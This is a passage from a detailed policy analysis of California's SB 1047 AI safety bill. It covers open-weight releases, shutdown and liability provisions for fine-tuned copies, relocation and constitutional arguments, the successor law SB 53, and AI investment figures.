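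The fixed-cost argument is therefore strongest for a company about to reach the threshold. A company that spent $95 million on computing for a new model would have paid nothing to comply with the bill. Had it spent $105 million and used more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to pay about $4 million for the lean program or $17 million for the heavy one, and the attorney general could have sued it. Some companies would have kept their spending to $99 million, which would have protected the largest developers from a few of their most serious challengers. But a company that could raise $105 million for one training run could probably have raised another $4 million.

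## Would the bill have ended open-weight releases?

The final bill did not ban open-weight models, and published figures and outside estimates suggest that the largest ones companies had released by the end of 2025 were too small for it to cover. But it could have stopped a developer from releasing a covered model that became seriously dangerous once someone removed its safeguards. Opponents said that developers can't switch off copies other people have downloaded or control how those people modify them. The August amendments resolved the complaint about switching off copies but only partly addressed the one about modified copies.

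### Switching off a downloaded model

The July text defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". In Andreessen Horowitz's August letter, Jaikumar Ramaswamy pointed out that "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. He concluded that a developer had to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model, including copies on strangers' computers, which no developer that publishes its weights can do.

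He had found a drafting flaw, but the bill probably did not impose the duty he described. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would have been exempt as a derivative outside the developer's control. But the same copy was also a covered model, because it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the text had no exemption for covered models. The words "any of" caused the opposite problem, because read literally they meant that a developer able to stop its own training run could already carry out a full shutdown.

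A judge interpreting this wording would have looked at what the legislature meant. Ramaswamy acknowledged elsewhere in his letter that courts consider a law's purpose and legislative history when its words are ambiguous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written in June that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". A developer of open models would probably have won such a case, but it would have had to release a model worth $100 million or more without being sure of that.

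MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that an earlier draft, from 5 June, exempted models released under standard licenses, in response to worries that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was hard to interpret and didn't go far enough. The committee then replaced the whole definition with a shorter one that left out the exemption.

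Wiener nevertheless told Zoe Lofgren on 11 August, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the bill was "clear" on this point. It became clear only with the amendments announced four days later. In the final text, a full shutdown covered "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives controlled by a developer. After that change, it was wrong to say that the shutdown requirement banned open-source AI. Mowshowitz argues that the clause exempted open models from a safety rule that closed models had to meet. He thinks this could be dangerous, because nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be harmful.

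A smaller version of the flaw remained in the cybersecurity clause. It required developers to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer" from unsafe modification, and again it is unclear whether "controlled by the developer" applies to the model as well as the derivatives. This mattered less because the clause required only reasonable protections appropriate to the risks.

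Ramaswamy also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch. The committee had already explained that the developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that runs a model instead of into the model itself. A company that can turn off its own servers doesn't need hidden code in the weights. Fei-Fei Li's fear that programmers would avoid models somebody could switch off therefore made sense for people renting access to a model, but not for people running downloaded weights on their own machines. For people running downloaded weights on a rented cluster, the bill required the operator to be able to cut off their models only if they used enough computing to train a covered model.

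In its analysis of a later AI bill, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and contrasted this with SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

### When someone removes the safeguards

The stronger objection concerned modified copies. Suppose a company spends $140 million training a covered model, teaches it to refuse requests for help with weapons, and publishes the weights. A week later, a stranger spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a copy so that it no longer refuses anything. A third person uses that copy to plan an attack that kills hundreds of people. Researchers have shown repeatedly since 2023 that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals.

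The bill would have required a developer to explain in its safety protocol, before training, how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The final text, as reproduced by AGORA, explicitly defined that term to include removing safeguards against misuse. A developer of open models that tested only the version with its safeguards intact would therefore have struggled to show that it had taken reasonable care. The obvious precaution was to remove the safeguards in-house before release and measure how much the model then helped with the harms listed in the bill.

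If the model gave no more help than a textbook with its refusals removed, the company could have published the weights. If it gave serious new help, the refusals would have been a weak safeguard, because anyone could remove them for a few hundred dollars. The bill prohibited a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm from the model or its derivatives, so the company would probably have had to keep the weights private. It could still have sold access through its own servers if it could control the risk by watching for misuse and cutting off customers who misused the model.

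Most of the hard cases fall between these. A test might show that the stripped model saves a trained biologist some time but doesn't make a novice dangerous. The company would then have had to decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable, knowing that it couldn't take the model back. A closed developer that misjudges the risk can add a filter the next day. Reasonable care would therefore often have required more caution from a company about to publish its weights than from a closed developer with the same test result.

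That company could have taken other precautions, such as giving trusted outside experts access first or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers including members of EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that filtering the data made a model much harder to retrain for dangerous biology, although the model could still use such information if someone supplied it. Developers didn't have that result in 2024. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harmful actions could be traced to the model or derivative responsible. Open developers would have had to do little to comply, since the requirement applied only "to the extent reasonably possible" and anyone who has the weights can remove most identifying marks.

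The bill would have made the original developer responsible for guaranteeing the safety of copies that others fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the compute used in the original training. Even the committee's staff wrote of this requirement, "It is not clear that this is possible." By their figures, GPT-4's original training used about 65 million times as much text as fine-tuning needs to start changing a model's behavior. The August change to reasonable care partly addressed this concern, because developers no longer had to give assurances about the outcome. But they still had to test for the enormous number of ways other people could change their models.

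The standard of care may also have favored closed models. A court would have considered, among other factors, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Closed developers can monitor users, suspend accounts and update their safeguards, so a careful open developer's protocol could have looked weaker by comparison. The listed factors did not include the benefits of open release, such as letting outsiders study a model or giving small companies an alternative to the largest suppliers. But the list was not exhaustive, so a developer could still have argued that these benefits made a small risk reasonable.

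Ramaswamy claimed that the bill favored closed models, arguing that a proposed advisory committee on open source could issue guidelines that would only add to open developers' burdens. The final text does not include that committee. A stronger argument for his claim was that rules written for every developer would be harder to satisfy for those that give up control of their models.

### Which harms would have counted

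The attack in the example would not automatically have made the original developer liable. Mowshowitz stresses that the developer's own failure to take reasonable care, not just the model's involvement, had to cause or materially enable the harm. The bill itself stated the duty of care separately from the definition of critical harm, which covered harm caused or materially enabled by a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. In practice, the attorney general would have needed to show both carelessness and a link to the harm to recover damages for it. Because the definition mentioned release, a developer could not have argued that publishing the weights was irrelevant.

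The bill didn't define "materially enable", which Mowshowitz takes to mean a significant contribution. If an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding with existing tools, a model that raises the chance to 1.1% has made little difference, while one that raises it to 10% has probably enabled the attack. Real cases would be harder to judge because nobody can measure such probabilities precisely, and an increase from 1% to 2% could be argued either way.

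The exclusion for public information would have protected a developer whose model only repeated what an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, in sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". An open model below the thresholds, such as DeepSeek-V3, would have counted as a source, so each capable but cheaply trained model published would have widened the exclusion for every developer. But if two covered models gave the same dangerous information, neither developer could have used the other's model to qualify for the exclusion. Each could still have argued that its own model made no difference to an attack.

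This exclusion applied only to information, so it would not have helped the developer of a model that carried out a cyberattack itself. In that case, the question would have been whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the model.

Open developers also had to worry about later discoveries. Someone might find a new way to draw out dangerous abilities two years after the release, when the company could do nothing about the copies already downloaded. The bill required developers to review their safeguards every year, but that would have helped only with later releases. Courts are supposed to judge care by what a sensible developer knew when it acted, but Andrew Ng feared that a jury would judge with hindsight. His fear was reasonable, although open developers already faced that risk under ordinary negligence law.

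### Who was responsible for a fine-tuned copy

A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only above the fine-tuning thresholds, which meant spending about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. Below them, Mowshowitz writes, the original developer remained responsible. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he had defended an earlier threshold of 25% of the original compute, arguing that below it the original developer "did most of the work". That is true of a model's abilities, which come mostly from the expensive original training, but less true of removing the safeguards, which costs little and is someone else's decision.

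Calvin presents the $10 million minimum added in August as a protection for people who fine-tune models. It did protect small companies that adapt models, but it also left the companies that publish them exposed, which open developers might not have welcomed. Under the July text, a state agency could have moved responsibility from the original developer to the fine-tuner at a much lower threshold from 2027. The committee had created this power partly because it doubted how far the original developer could be responsible. After August, fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million could never shift responsibility.

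Even above the thresholds, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. It would have had to consider in its protocol whether others could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that led to a critical harm, so it could not have ignored a danger just because exploiting it would take $50 million of fine-tuning.

The final text's clause on fine-tuned derivatives looks like a drafting error. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) shows that the July draft counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever it cost. The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. The drafters probably copied the cost requirement from the definition of a covered model, where it protected people doing cheap fine-tuning. In the definition of a derivative, it instead removed cheaply fine-tuned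 copies from the category for which the original developer was responsible.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Literal reading | Supporters' reading |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Not a derivative, unless another category applies | Derivative, original developer responsible |
| $20 million, below 3 × 10^25 operations | Derivative, original developer responsible | Same |
| $50 million, above 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model, fine-tuner responsible | Same |

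Read literally, the bill would have made Meta responsible for a $20 million modification of a covered Llama model, but perhaps not for the $50,000 modification that removed its safeguards. That reading would have removed the basis for open-source developers' strongest objection to the bill, but it would also have defeated much of the bill's purpose.

Law firms described the clause differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the $10 million condition, while Pillsbury leaves it out and lists covered models that have been fine-tuned. Neither firm's passage on the definition mentions the oddity. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) calls the bill's definitions "expansive" and likely to capture later modifications, which fits the supporters' reading better than the literal one.

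A developer would have been unwise to rely on the literal reading. A copy "combined with other software" counted as a derivative at any cost, and almost everyone who uses a model connects it to some other program. Some ways of removing safeguards don't involve further training, and the bill covered those separately. If publishing the original model made the dangerous copy possible, the original may also have materially enabled the harm, whether or not the copy was a derivative. Courts would also have had to interpret the bill "liberally" to achieve its purposes, so a judge would have had good reason to reject a reading that excluded the cheapest and most obvious form of misuse.

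### Open models and the thresholds

All of this applied only to covered models. The table below uses the method described earlier to estimate the training compute of several well-known open models. The figures for Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 are estimates by Epoch AI, and the one for gpt-oss is based on the chip-hours OpenAI reported.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Operations | Cost at $2 an hour |
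|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $53 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | $42 million |
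| **The bill's thresholds** | | **10^26** | **$100 million** |

None of them reached either threshold. The newer models were all further away than Llama 3.1 405B, most of them by a factor of ten or more. This was largely because their developers had switched to designs that use only part of the model for each token. Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral published in December 2025, has 41 billion active weights, so it would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations, more than 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

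In 2024, the AI Alliance expected open models to reach the bill's compute threshold soon. Open models improved greatly but did not reach it, at least through 2025. Later models are harder to check because developers don't always say how much data they used, so an open model covered by the bill could have appeared in 2026 without outsiders being able to prove it.

SB 1047 would clearly have covered Grok-3, since its estimated training compute was well above the threshold. In August 2025 Elon Musk said that xAI would publish Grok-3's weights in about six months. Before publishing them, xAI would have had to test what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Waiting a year or more after a model's first release would have made this easier, since the company would know how people had tried to misuse the model and smaller open models might have caught up by then.

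### What OpenAI and Meta did without the law

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows that a company can assess an open model for danger and still publish it. The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, noting that nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

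To imitate a capable attacker, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It reported that the altered versions still did worse than o3, one of its closed models, and stayed below the level its safety policy classed as high risk. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but they did not greatly advance what open models could already do. OpenAI cited these results when explaining its decision to release.

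Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a modified version, compared it with what people could already get, and then decided. SB 1047 would have required much the same process for a covered model. But because gpt-oss passed its tests, its release doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the modified model had been dangerous, or if the attorney general could have sued over a mistaken judgment. OpenAI also had the staff and computing power to run an attack on its own model, which a newer company might have lacked. Still, the argument that nobody could responsibly assess an open model before releasing it looks much weaker after gpt-oss.

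Meta, by contrast, became more cautious about open releases. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". A year later, he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that he expected Meta to keep sharing leading open models, but said some models were becoming too large for many outsiders to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

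The company had also postponed its largest Llama model, Behemoth, announced in April 2025. Behemoth has 288 billion active weights, and Meta described a training dataset of more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on that much data, its training took about 5 × 10^25 operations, about half of the bill's compute threshold.

SB 1047 could not have caused Meta's shift on open releases, since Newsom had vetoed the bill in 2024. If he had signed it, opponents would probably have pointed to the shift as proof they were right. Meta's reasons suggest that the supply of open models depended at least as much on whether publishing them suited the companies that could afford to train them as on regulation. Zuckerberg's safety concern was also close to the one behind the bill, and a law against publishing dangerous models has little effect on a company that already withholds them.

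### What small firms and researchers could have lost

The worry that small companies would suffer indirectly was sound in principle. Startups that fine-tune open models had no duties under the bill, but they can only adapt what larger companies publish. If the law had made those companies withhold the weights of their best models, startups would have had to use older models or pay for access to closed ones. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, concedes that it could have hurt startups in this way, but he argues that a model shouldn't be released if doing so is incompatible with reasonable care, no matter who would benefit.

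His reply works for dangerous models, but less well for a harmless model that a company keeps private because its lawyers can't be sure it is harmless. If the company published the model, it would bear the risk of a lawsuit, while most of the benefits would go to other people. A developer like Meta, which gives its weights away, can't recover the cost of that risk by charging users more. So the bill could have discouraged some safe releases as well as unsafe ones, and people outside the company might not have known whether a withheld model was safe.

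Most startups would have lost little. Every model in the table above would have remained available, and a startup that sorts invoices or summarizes medical notes seldom needs a model trained with 10^26 operations. Companies trying to compete with the leading closed products would have lost more. A delay of a few months could also have hurt a startup if a rival that could afford the best closed model used the time to win its customers.

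Mowshowitz argues that most academic research doesn't use the most advanced models because running them costs too much. A rough calculation supports this. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a conventional model on about 20 tokens per weight, so one trained with 10^26 operations would have roughly 900 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 1.8 terabytes, and a university would need at least 23 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $33,000 a month.

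Some university groups could pay that for a short project, and many more could share a model run by a public computing center. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic and other companies have been willing to give researchers access to closed models. That helps researchers who study a model's answers, but those who study its internal workings need the weights. A company can also withdraw access or refuse a project it dislikes. Li was right that closed access is a poor substitute for open weights in some kinds of research, but the bill would have affected that research only if a developer had wanted to publish a covered model and the law had stopped it.

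Foreign models would have filled much of any gap in American open-weight releases. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI had published some of the strongest open models, and American startups could download them. By their published training figures, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were far below the bill's thresholds, so SB 1047 would have put no safety duties on their developers. It was unclear whether the bill covered larger foreign models. Wiener told Lofgren that it applied to any developer doing business in California, but Ramaswamy pointed out that the text contained no such condition. Either way, California would have had trouble enforcing the law against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

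These models would not have suited every startup. Some American customers, especially government agencies, won't accept a Chinese model, and a startup that sells to them would have needed an American or European one. A company might also have to check a Chinese model for political censorship before using it. Startups without such customers could have switched with little difficulty, particularly if they had not yet built their product around a Llama model.

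Foreign releases would also have made it easier for American developers to publish. Once a capable model below the thresholds was freely available, any dangerous information it provided would have counted as public, and an American company could have released a covered model that provided no additional dangerous information. For this type of harm, the bill could have held back American open models only if they were ahead of every other downloadable model.

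## Would companies and investment have left California?

Y Combinator's founders predicted that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California. They wrote, "Non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written", a claim Wiener quoted in his reply. According to Geek News Central, they called this a "massive incentive" to move and warned that the state could lose its AI talent. Meta wrote to legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

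Wiener answered that moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. If he was right, a company that moved to Austin would have paid for the move and still had to comply. Much of the prediction therefore depended on how far the bill applied outside California.

### The missing territorial clause

Wiener described a clause that his bill did not contain. In the Legislature's final text, the definitions of "developer" and "person" require no link to California. The only geographic limit is in the definition of critical infrastructure, which must matter to safety or security "in the state". Wiener compared the bill to California's data privacy law, but that law expressly applies to companies that do business in California.

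Jaikumar Ramaswamy pointed out the omission on 2 August, in Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Nine days later, Wiener repeated his claim to Lofgren in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, but the August amendments did not add the clause.

Although SB 1047 set no territorial limit, Ramaswamy concluded that it would not reach developers outside California, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. He cited a case in which a court refused to apply California labor law to a nonresident's work in other states, even though the employee sometimes worked in California. On his reading, developers could avoid the bill by moving away, as Y Combinator's founders had said.

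The presumption doesn't settle whether the bill would have covered a company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Los Angeles, because only some of the regulated activity takes place in Texas. A court might have decided that the duties before training did not apply to the work in Texas, but that the ban on releasing a dangerous model did apply to sales in Los Angeles. The company would then still have had to test the model to comply with the ban.

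The table compares the three readings.

| What the company does | Literal text | Wiener's reading | Ramaswamy's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters but still sells the model in California | Covered | Covered | Not covered, though a court might apply the release rules |
| Moves and withholds one model, but sells other products in California | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ends all business in California | Covered on paper, but hard to enforce | Not covered | Not covered |

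So moving the headquarters would have helped only if a court had accepted Ramaswamy's reading. A cautious company would probably have waited for a ruling before asking hundreds of employees to move.

### The constitutional argument

Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade far more than the local benefits justify. He called the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil", since the law already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

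The main recent case Ramaswamy relied on was *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate. Ramaswamy was right that a majority of the justices still supported weighing a law's burdens against its benefits, but he didn't mention that California won. The justices also rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how companies operate in other states.

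SB 1047 was in one respect more vulnerable than the pork law, which applied only to meat sold in California. Read literally, the bill would have covered a model that a company trained in Texas and never offered to a Californian. A judge could have avoided the problem by limiting the bill to developers with some business in the state, which is what Wiener said he meant. The text also allowed a court to strike down one application of the bill and keep the rest.

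Ramaswamy's two arguments are also in tension. If the bill applied only within California, it would have burdened interstate trade much less, but if it applied to developers everywhere, they could not have escaped it by moving.

The constitutional argument continued after the bill failed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on the grounds that they interfere with interstate commerce. The order did not itself invalidate any state law.

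### What leaving would have cost

California accounts for about 14% of US economic output. A company with $1 billion in American sales, spread in proportion to output, would earn about $140 million there. If it kept half of that after paying to run its models, it would give up $70 million a year by withdrawing. Complying with SB 1047 for a $140 million training run would have cost between $4.4 million and $18.2 million, according to the rough estimates given earlier. Even at the higher figure, withdrawing would have saved money only for a company with less than about $260 million in American sales. A company very worried about lawsuits might still have withdrawn at a loss.

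This calculation doesn't apply to a laboratory with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while saying that it would release no product until it had built a superintelligent system. It had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and a company like that could have closed its California office without losing any customers. This supports Ramaswamy's argument that the danger was greater because the bill regulated developers even if they never sold a model.

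A company leaving California would still have had to persuade its researchers to move. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so an engineer who didn't want to leave San Francisco could have joined a nearby competitor. This helps explain why AI companies have kept their research teams in the Bay Area but built so many of their data centers in other states, where they can get the cheap power and land they need.

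NVCA (2024) warned that small teams would relocate, but its letter described an outdated draft that required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The legislature had removed that standard in June. A small team that trained no covered model would have had no safety duties to avoid by moving. It might have left for fear of stricter laws later, but that fear would have depended little on the details of SB 1047.

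Lofgren thought companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions", which is a much smaller step than moving. Most venture-funded startups already incorporate in Delaware and work wherever they like. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2025 that it was moving its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada over complaints about Delaware's courts, and it kept its offices in California. None of the three readings of SB 1047 depended on where a company was incorporated.

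### Meta, Apple and the European Union

Lofgren and Ramaswamy both cited Meta's announcement in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union. Lofgren attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules". Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and *Axios* reported at the time that the company's main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on European users' data.

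That kind of privacy rule affects the data that goes into a model, so a company can't satisfy it by testing the finished product. SB 1047 did not restrict training data. Meta also released its text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe the same month, which suggests it was not avoiding European AI regulation in general.

Meta kept up the restriction. Its licenses for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the European Union, although Europeans could use products that other companies had built with them. A company could have written a similar license for California, which would have hurt startups there that build on open models. But the license would have done little to protect the company from SB 1047, since neither the bill's literal text nor Wiener's reading of it made an exception for such licenses.

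Ramaswamy's other example was Apple, which said in June 2024 that it might delay several features in Europe, including its AI tools. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. The AI features reached European iPhones the following spring.

The Meta and Apple cases are good evidence that large companies will withhold products to avoid a law or pressure lawmakers, but poor evidence that they will relocate, because neither company moved its headquarters or research in response. Companies that will give up European customers might also give up Californian ones, since Europe has more than ten times as many people. But Meta and Apple could leave a feature out of Europe without disrupting their own workforces. A Californian company that withheld a model from its home state would have had to keep it from its neighbors,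 many of its business customers and perhaps its own staff outside work.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The bill followed a report by experts Newsom had convened, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of the relocation claim, because it regulates many of the same companies in the same state.

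California's 2025 law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 1047, it has no minimum training cost. If the price of computing fell to $1 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that run, but SB 53 would. The total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A startup that fine-tunes another company's model with little computing doesn't qualify, because it hasn't used that much computing itself.

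Most of the heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must explain how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights from theft. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

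A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers, so the attorney general can't use it to fine smaller ones.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
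|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Over 10^26 operations | Same |
| **Financial test** | Over $100 million of compute | Over $500 million of revenue for the main duties |
| **Published safety plan** | Required | Required of large developers |
| **Release of dangerous models** | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| **Independent audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Ability to shut models down** | Required | None |
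| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| **Damages for harm** | Attorney general could seek them | No new liability |
| **Checks on cloud customers** | Required | None |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
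| **CalCompute plan** | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded |

The legislature made SB 53 less demanding as the bill advanced. The July version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have set the revenue threshold at $100 million and required audits from 2030. Late changes listed by the California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

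A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Under SB 1047, a first violation on a $140 million training run could have cost up to $14 million, and the state could also have sought damages. SB 53 is stricter in one way, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing document even if nobody has been harmed or endangered.

Companies stayed in California after SB 53, which is some evidence that they would have stayed under SB 1047. Their leaving would have been very strong evidence of the opposite, but their staying is weaker evidence because they might accept a law about paperwork and still leave over liability and a ban on some releases. SB 53 also provides little evidence about companies like Safe Superintelligence, which have plenty of capital but not enough revenue to count as large developers under that law. SB 1047 would have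 imposed its full duties on these companies if they trained a covered model, and they were the ones best able to leave.

### How the companies responded

SB 53 attracted much less opposition than SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025 and the Assembly 45 to 7 in September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the July version, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted it amended.

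Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it would prefer a federal law, but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. In December, shortly before the law took effect, it published a document explaining how it would comply.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to federal or European ones. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed what it saw as a path toward harmonizing state and federal rules. The law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, since the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, but only for reporting incidents.

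Meta called the law a positive step toward balanced regulation. A month before the signing, however, it had announced a political fund to support candidates for California state office who favored lighter AI rules.

Andreessen Horowitz was the most critical of the five. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited SB 53 with considering startups' needs, but said it still regulated how companies develop AI and could squeeze out startups and entrench the largest companies. The firm had made the same argument in 2024, although the main duties now applied only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The firm also helped fund Leading the Future, a national political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state regulation. Y Combinator was much less visible in the debate over SB 53 than it had been in 2024.

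None of the five announced it would leave California because of the law. The critics put their effort into elections and a federal law that would override state laws, which makes sense if they thought moving would not solve their problem.

Legislation in other states also made leaving California less useful. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that SB 53 resembled the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had already passed. The version that passed in June 2025 applied to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, a kind of territorial clause that SB 1047 lacked. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers also took up the subject in SB 315. A company that sold its models nationally could move from San Francisco to Texas and still have to comply in New York. In 2024 no other state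 had such a law, so Y Combinator's founders had better reason to think that only California's rules mattered.

### Investment during and after the fight

Investors did not slow down while the legislature was debating SB 1047. NVCA reported that Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024 by early August. The other $128 billion averages $32 billion a year from 2020 to 2023, so investors put almost as much into these companies in seven months of 2024 as in an average full year before. They may have expected a veto, but they invested before knowing whether there would be one.

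Investment in AI companies based in the San Francisco Bay Area grew from about $27 billion in 2023 to about $122 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase, which tracks startup investment. A few very large deals account for much of the 2025 total, including $40 billion for OpenAI, $16.5 billion for Anthropic and $14.3 billion from Meta for a stake in the data company Scale AI. Without those three companies, the 2025 total is about $51 billion, nearly twice the total for 2023.

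For most of 2025 California had no law like SB 1047 in force, so that year's growth can't show how investors would have reacted to one. The first months of 2026 are a better test, at least of SB 53. In February, six weeks after that law took effect, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $30 billion. Anthropic is one of the companies SB 53 regulates most heavily, and the law evidently didn't deter its investors.

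A modest loss could still go unnoticed in these totals because they more than quadrupled in two years. If SB 53 had driven away 5% of the Bay Area's AI funding at the 2025 level, the region would have lost about $6 billion, which is less than half of Anthropic's largest round that year and too little to detect in the totals.

Company counts are less useful than funding figures because official statistics have no separate category for AI. An article on Publicnow opposing SB 1047 used one AI-related industry as a substitute, and reported 3,496 workplaces and 111,259 jobs in California in 2023. That industry includes many businesses unrelated to training large models, so a change in its size would be weak evidence of either bill's effects. The statistics also don't count founders who considered San Francisco but chose New York.

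### Who left, and why

Ramaswamy gave three examples of established companies moving or expanding outside California. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas, and Apple announced a large campus in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in Cupertino. He also named HP, but the article he cited was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company, which moved to Houston to save money and recruit staff. All three decisions dated from 2020 or 2021, before any state had proposed a law like SB 1047. Ramaswamy also noted that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. His examples show that Wiener was too dismissive when he wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing", but they don't show that AI safety rules cause companies to move.

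In the most famous departure of 2024, Elon Musk said in July that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. He blamed a California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. In August he supported SB 1047. In February 2026, Texas-based SpaceX acquired xAI, one of the few companies known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Musk justified the merger with plans for data centers in space. No well-known AI company has publicly named SB 53, or the threat of another AI safety law, as its reason for leaving California.

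Opponents were right that "even a marginal shift" of startups could hurt the state budget (International Center for Law & Economics, *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, 2024). The industry described on Publicnow generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023, so losing one worker in twenty would have cost the state about $93 million. A single founder who moved away before selling $1 billion of shares could have cost it more, about $133 million at the top tax rate of 13.3%.

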